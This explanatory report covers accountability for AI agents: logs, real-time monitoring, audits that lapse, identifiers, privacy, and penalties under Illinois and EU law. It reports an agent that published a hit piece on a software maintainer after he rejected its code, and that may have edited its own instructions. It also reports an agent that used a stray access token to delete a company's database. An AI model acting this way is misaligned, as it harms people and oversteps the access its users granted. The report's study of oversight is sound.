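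Logs help mainly after damage has been done, while real-time monitoring can sometimes prevent it. Monitoring software checks each action as it happens and can pause a suspicious one until a person approves it, much as banks do with unusual card payments. But it can catch only problems that are recognisable at that moment. It might flag a payment to a new foreign supplier, whereas a slightly biased hiring agent could make thousands of decisions before anyone noticed a pattern.

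### Audit conclusions that expire

An audit report could also state when readers should stop relying on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor has reviewed the change.

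Cedar's January report could have stated that it applied only while the agent used a particular model and had no access to payments. Software could have checked the running agent against those conditions every hour. The report would then have lapsed the day Cedar connected the payment tool in March, and the auditor could have tested how the agent handled payments without repeating the rest of the audit.

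It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI. If every edit to Cedar's instructions required a review and the company made three edits a week, the auditor would have to do more than 150 reviews a year. But a single new sentence can change how an agent behaves, so ignoring all edits would also be a mistake. A reasonable compromise might be a full review for any new model, tool or permission, and a short automated test for changes in wording.

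Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that can change from day to day. This would make better use of scarce auditors than repeating the whole audit more often.

Scheduled retesting is a useful backstop because the company may not report a change or may not realise that it matters. If changes happen at random times, the average delay before the next test is six months with yearly testing and about six weeks with quarterly testing. With quarterly tests, the auditor would have tested Cedar's payment powers in April instead of the following January.

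Companies can already buy quarterly retesting. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, and the accountants' body AICPA have announced a service that combines this retesting with a conventional examination of a company's controls, according to Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry. KPMG has had one of its own agents certified and says other holders include the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey.

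Zeltser points out important gaps in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and which tools and data to include. Cedar could therefore leave the payment tool out of its agent's certification, and a careless customer might assume that the certificate covered payments. The seller also chooses its auditor, although AIUC does the technical testing. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas certifiers for the comparable ISO standard need outside accreditation.

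### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier work to argue that he was a hypocrite. Nobody had yet claimed responsibility, and the agent was still running.

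In his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site where programmers had been discussing the code. He found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This is fairly good evidence that the agent was working without close supervision, but it doesn't establish whether a person ordered the post.

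The operator later came forward anonymously, and the AI Incident Database (2026) records Shambaugh's account of what they told him. They denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. They had run the agent with OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install themselves, and switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the post.

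The agent could edit the file that contained its instructions. The instructions were to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but not to attack anyone. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an AI.

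**An identifier** linked to the operator would have let GitHub tell them on the first day to stop the agent. The agent had a stable account name, but the name didn't identify the operator. But the identifier would not have shown whether the operator had ordered the post or knew nothing about it.

A log would have been the best way to distinguish those two possibilities. It could have recorded every message from the operator to the agent, and who added each line to the instructions and when. But someone other than the operator would have needed to keep a copy, since an operator who had ordered the attack could delete the order from the log.

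An audit of the models beforehand would probably have found nothing relevant, because there was no sign that the operator had used a special trick to bypass their safeguards. An audit of the whole agent might have revealed the problem if the auditor had rejected some of the agent's work and watched what it did next. Even then, the audit's conclusion should have lapsed once anyone, including the agent, edited its instructions. A government is also unlikely to make a hobbyist pay for an audit.

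An audit would have been more useful to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's main database and backups in nine seconds. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

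PocketOS already knew whose agent it was and which command the agent had sent, so better identifiers and logs would have added little. An auditor who checked what each token allowed could have found the danger in advance. A certificate for Cursor's agent alone would not have helped, because the token belonged to PocketOS and another company had designed the permissions. PocketOS did get its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*

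### Privacy and surveillance

If an agent books someone's travel, answers their messages and pays their doctor, its log records much of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or AI companies could misuse such records, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because much of what agents do passes through one company.

One proposal is to limit how much detail and how many records each party can see. A regulator that wants to know how many agents make payments needs only totals. An investigator who wants a named user's records would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Real-time monitoring can also work without anyone storing the data afterwards.

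Some harms take months to appear, and deleting data quickly can destroy evidence of them. A hiring agent's logs might be needed long after the company has stopped using the agent. Longer retention is easier to justify for a hiring agent than for a personal assistant.

Users may not want to see everything either. *A Life of Its Own*, a November 2026 study of AI companions, describes a user who set up an email channel partly so that she wouldn't have to read her agent's letters. The letters went to real people, who hadn't agreed to the arrangement. Another user rarely interfered with her agent's diaries but stepped in when the agent revealed her occupation on a public forum. These cases suggest recording what an agent sends to other people and what it reveals about its user, while leaving more of its other activity private.

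### Agents that people run themselves

MJ Rathbun's operator could have removed any identifier or log that came with the software. Someone who wants to run a harmful agent has an even stronger reason to remove them, and a rule that applies only to the big AI companies won't stop that person.

Chan and colleagues reply that agents need other people's services to do much, and those services can refuse agents without identifiers. A bank could turn away an unidentified agent even if it ran on its owner's own laptop. Cloud companies could also question customers who run very large numbers of agents.

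An agent can try to avoid such checks by pretending to be a person, so they work best where a service already verifies its customers. Banks do, but GitHub lets people open accounts under invented names. Making everyone prove their identity before suggesting a correction to software would be a heavy burden to impose to catch a few bad agents.

Services might also accept agents only from a few large companies, which would leave users with less choice and those companies with more power. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source tools that would let anyone add a valid identifier to an agent. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Governments could also require identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

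### Too many records and too many agents

If Cedar's agent handles 500 invoices a day and takes 40 steps on each, it will produce 20,000 log entries a day, or 7.3 million a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's entries would take up about 15 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. But reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person around 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

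Cedar could keep full details only for important actions, such as payments, and use software to pick out unusual actions for a person to read. But it shouldn't replace the original entries with summaries. *SARC* (2026) warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" can hide whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it alone. Summaries also hid important evidence in Anthropic's experiment with saboteur models.

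Agents that create other agents make the records harder to follow. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another. Newer designs attach the whole chain of authority to each action. In *SARC*, a sub-agent can do only what everyone above it in the chain is allowed to do, and cancelling a permission anywhere in the chain removes it from everyone below.

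A limit on each payment doesn't limit total spending. If Cedar's agent creates ten sub-agents and each makes one $5,000 payment, they spend $50,000 without breaking the rule. The system in *Provable Authority* also sets a total limit and reserves part of it before each payment, so two sub-agents can't both spend the last $5,000.

Shared sub-agents are more complicated. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent authorisation is valid. If Cedar's finance team withdrew its permission, for example, the sales team could keep using the same sub-agent.

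All of this assumes a new agent gets its authority through the chain. An agent that finds a forgotten token, as the one at PocketOS did, can act outside the chain, so the service that accepts the token also has to limit what it allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing systems treat enforcing such limits and tracing actions to a person as separate tasks. Cedar's bank might therefore block an eleventh payment but be unable to tell who authorised the first ten.

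## What follows when an audit finds a fault

Suppose that in 2028 an Illinois auditor reports that Alder, the fictional developer, released a model without the biological weapons test its own framework required. The auditor can't make Alder run the test or withdraw the model. If Alder doesn't correct the fault voluntarily, someone else has to act on the report, and different laws provide for different consequences:

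| Consequence | Illinois act | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | The auditor recommends improvements, but the developer needn't make them | The company must follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why not, and the Commission can order changes | The Commission can order changes |
| **Publication** | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report | No compulsory audit report |
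| **Fine** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Private lawsuit** | Only under other laws | Possible in national courts | Depends on national law |
| **Halt to deployment** | No express power | Temporary suspension by a court, in extreme cases | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
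| **Lost insurance or contracts** | Up to insurers and customers | Up to insurers and customers | Up to insurers and customers |

### Getting the fault corrected

Under the Illinois act, Alder could publish the auditor's recommendation and then ignore it. Alder would break its framework again only if it skipped another required test.

The European rule for large online platforms is stricter. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a duty to implement the auditor's recommendations if the report isn't positive. But a company can refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons in writing, and X did so after its first audit. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, had found basic gaps in how X assessed the risks from its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation. According to DSA Observatory, X replied that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with these duties and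 might disagree with the auditor. X's new auditor, BDO, then gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, which helps explain why it reported no failures.

An order from a regulator is harder to refuse, but it can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Temu in October 2024 and fined it in May 2026. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan for fixing the problems and gave the company four more months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). AI developers release new models every few months, so an order that took this long might concern a model no longer in use. An order to change the developer's testing procedures would stay relevant for longer.

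### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that it is caught and fined, F is the fine, and G is what it gains from the breach. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning famous in 1968.

Suppose Alder has $20 billion in annual revenue and gained $20 million by skipping the test and launching a week earlier. Illinois can fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, which Alder takes in about every 26 minutes. Even if Alder were certain to pay the maximum, it would still gain $19 million. The maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer the act covers, and a smaller share for larger ones.

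The fine is far from certain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the auditor finds the lapse, a 70% chance that the published report describes it clearly, and a 50% chance that the attorney general then sues and wins. The probability of a fine is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 24.5%, so the expected fine is about $245,000.

Maximum fines under the EU AI Act increase with the size of the company. *Article 101* of the act sets the maximum for general-purpose models, and *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the act's other fines.

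| Type of breach | Maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue | Lowest p that would deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, first violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Illinois act, later violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 3.3% |
| EU Digital Services Act | $1.2 billion | 1.7% |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |

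Maximum penalties in the other American states are no higher than in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same caps for New York and a maximum of $1 million for California.

Small fines can enforce duties that cost little to meet. If filing the Illinois disclosure statement costs a developer $10,000, filing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a full year's fine ($365,000) is above about 3%, and the state will easily notice that a well-known developer is missing from its list. Fines are less certain to enforce the duty to hire an auditor, because a thorough audit could cost $1 million or more a year, about as much as the largest fine for a first violation. Skipping the audit is clearly unprofitable only if the $3 million cap applies and the state seeks close to the maximum.

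Illinois could raise its caps on fines, but that would give developers even more reason to keep their frameworks vague. If breaking a promise could cost $600 million, Alder's lawyers would want the six required tests removed from its framework. Much larger fines would therefore work better alongside minimum standards for the frameworks.

### What the European fines were based on

The Commission has used only a small part of its power to fine platforms. By July 2026 it had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

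The European Commission fined Temu for assessing its own risks poorly. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. An independent organisation bought products from the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu's parent company, PDD, had revenue of about €50 billion in 2024, so the fine was around 0.4% of that, compared with a cap of 6%. At the same rate Alder would pay $80 million, and p would need to be above 25% to deter it.

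The Commission's announcement lists Temu's risk reports, its answers to official questions, customs data and the test purchases as evidence, but no audit. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the decision against X also relied on other evidence: X's answers, independent studies, expert interviews and the Commission's own tests. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers who wanted its public data, although X's auditor had found nothing wrong on that point. X had rejected 95.8% of the researchers' applications.

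Regulators can also get a company to change without fining it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, Meta settled a case in November 2026 by agreeing to let Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content in two clicks. Facebook's first audit would have been little help with this, because the auditor skipped the basic rule on reporting tools. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists that rule among 14 provisions the auditor skipped because of Commission investigations.

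The Commission's newer powers to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Next Web notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

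### How redaction weakens public pressure

Where fines are low, bad publicity may be the larger threat, but that depends on what the public can read. Suppose Alder's published report includes the finding that the company "did not complete [redacted] before releasing [redacted]". A customer can't tell whether Alder skipped a biological weapons test or a minor check of its documentation, and Alder's explanation of the redactions might mention only "details of safety testing". There are good reasons to hide the questions in a biological weapons test, but it is much harder to justify hiding the fact that nobody ran the test.

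Europe limits redaction more tightly than Illinois. Platforms must justify each redaction to the European Commission. Under its guidance, generic claims don't count and a company can't declare a whole risk report confidential. The Commission and a national regulator get the complete report, whereas Illinois officials normally get only the redacted one.

The Commission has been less strict about its own transparency. It refused a request for one platform's risk report without assessing the report individually, and the European Ombudsman took the preliminary view that this was maladministration. The Commission's decision against X became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

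### Evidence from other industries

Research on factories, water suppliers and restaurants gives some idea of when inspections and publicity change what companies do.

California's workplace safety regulator used to randomly choose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors could impose fines, so the study doesn't show what inspections without penalties would achieve.

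Johnson (2020) studied publicity more directly. From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson compared workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with workplaces near employers just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

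Publicity can reduce violations even when customers can't switch suppliers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule made them report contamination and violations to the public every year. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to their customers, and their violations fell by 30–44% as a result. Suppliers test their own water, though, so some of the fall could reflect changes in testing.

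The best-known example, restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, is weaker than it first appeared. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the county made restaurants display their grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question and found no convincing evidence that the grades had improved public health. A salmonella outbreak in Southern California before the grades began had distorted the earlier comparison.

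A $40,000 fine or a contaminated water supply is easy to understand, and local workers and residents have reason to complain. A redacted report that finds "substantial compliance" will probably attract less attention. Annual reports don't guarantee improvement. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest this.

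### Insurers and customers

Lost business could deter Alder even though the Illinois fine can't. Based on the earlier figures, the published report would have a 49% chance of clearly exposing the skipped test. If Alder then lost business worth $50 million in profit, the expected loss would be $24.5 million, more than the $20 million it gained.

None of the three laws makes customers or insurers respond to a bad audit, but contracts can. A hospital could reserve the right to end its contract if an auditor reports a material deviation, and a government could buy only from developers with no unresolved faults. American companies that lie to the government about meeting such conditions can be sued for up to three times the government's losses. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, without admitting liability, paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance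 with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts.

An insurer can raise its price after a bad audit or refuse to renew. A company that hides the problem may have no cover at all. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, accusing the company of misstating how it protected its systems. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Insurers can also exclude AI risks altogether, in which case a developer pays no premium for those risks that a bad audit could raise.

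### Audits as evidence in court

The Illinois act doesn't let private citizens sue over a violation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone injured by Alder's model could therefore sue for negligence and use the audit report to argue that Alder knew about the skipped test. Alder has to keep the full report, so the court could probably obtain it.

Lawsuits can also correct faults that auditors miss. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Holznagel notes that campaigners had criticised Meta's version because it didn't stay switched on, but that the auditor reported no problem. Bits of Freedom then took Meta to court, and Meta had to change Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands.

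The prospect of a lawsuit can change what goes into an audit report. Cooley warns companies that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is sensible advice for a developer, but much of an audit's value to the public is that it helps regulators find problems.

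Something similar has already happened in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all, to avoid creating evidence. An Illinois auditor has to write a report, but Alder could still press for softer wording. It could also use its right to restrict the auditor's notes, which would leave less for a court to examine.

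One way to encourage developers to disclose faults is to keep audit reports out of lawsuits. Suppose a developer faces a possible $500 million claim, and telling its auditor about a fault would raise its chance of losing from 2% to 10%. Staying silent saves it an expected $40 million. If courts couldn't use the report, the developer would have less reason to hide the fault, and the auditor could help fix it before anyone was hurt. California considered a different protection in SB 813, a presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care, but dropped it.

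The argument against shielding audit reports from use in lawsuits is that a report may be the best evidence that a developer knew about a danger and did nothing. Without that evidence, victims might lose a case they deserved to win, and the developer would have less to fear from ignoring its auditor.

American law has compromises that could be adapted for AI. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes in lawsuits for damages, but victims can use the facts its investigators gathered. The Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for companies that find, report and promptly fix their own violations, but not if the law already required the monitoring that revealed the violations.

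That exception is a good guide for AI. A shield can persuade a company to commission a voluntary audit it would otherwise avoid, but large developers in Illinois will have to hire an auditor anyway. They may still not be candid with the auditor, and a penalty for misleading the auditor would address that more directly than a shield. The Illinois act doesn't list misleading an auditor as a separate violation, although the attorney general could argue that an audit based on incomplete evidence doesn't meet the law's requirements.

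### What the auditor risks

The civil penalties in the Illinois act apply to developers, not auditors. An auditor who misses Alder's skipped test through carelessness can't be fined under the act and has no licence to lose. Alder could sue for breach of contract, but a developer will rarely sue an auditor for being too lenient.

Outsiders who relied on the report would have a harder case. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender couldn't sue a borrower's accountants for mere negligence, because accountants might then owe unlimited sums to people they had never dealt with. Many American courts have since allowed more of these claims, though usually only from people the auditor knew would rely on its work. Someone with a physical injury may have a stronger claim. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good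 Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

Too much liability can also make auditors less useful. When European auditors give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, their official reason is that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. DSA Observatory suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", which left Meta to define the law's ambiguous terms.

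A reasonable rule might punish auditors who fake evidence or state conclusions without any basis, but protect those whose honest judgements turn out to be wrong. Regulators can already punish financial auditors for such misconduct. According to DSA Observatory, Britain's regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

### Employees who know what the auditor didn't see

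If Alder forged a record of the missing test, an ordinary audit might not detect it, but the engineer who was supposed to run the test would know. The Illinois act bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

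The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who retrained the model and noticed the forged date might not qualify. It also covers only reports to government authorities, managers and certain colleagues, so an employee who told the auditor about the forgery might have to rely on other laws for protection.

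Retaliation isn't among the violations that carry the $1 million penalty either, and employees can't sue under the act, so they would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act. Wilson Sonsini says California's AI law lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

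In August, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the EU launched a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

Illinois also meant to exempt employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption refers to reports made "under Section 30", while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, but an employee deciding whether to come forward may not want to depend on that.
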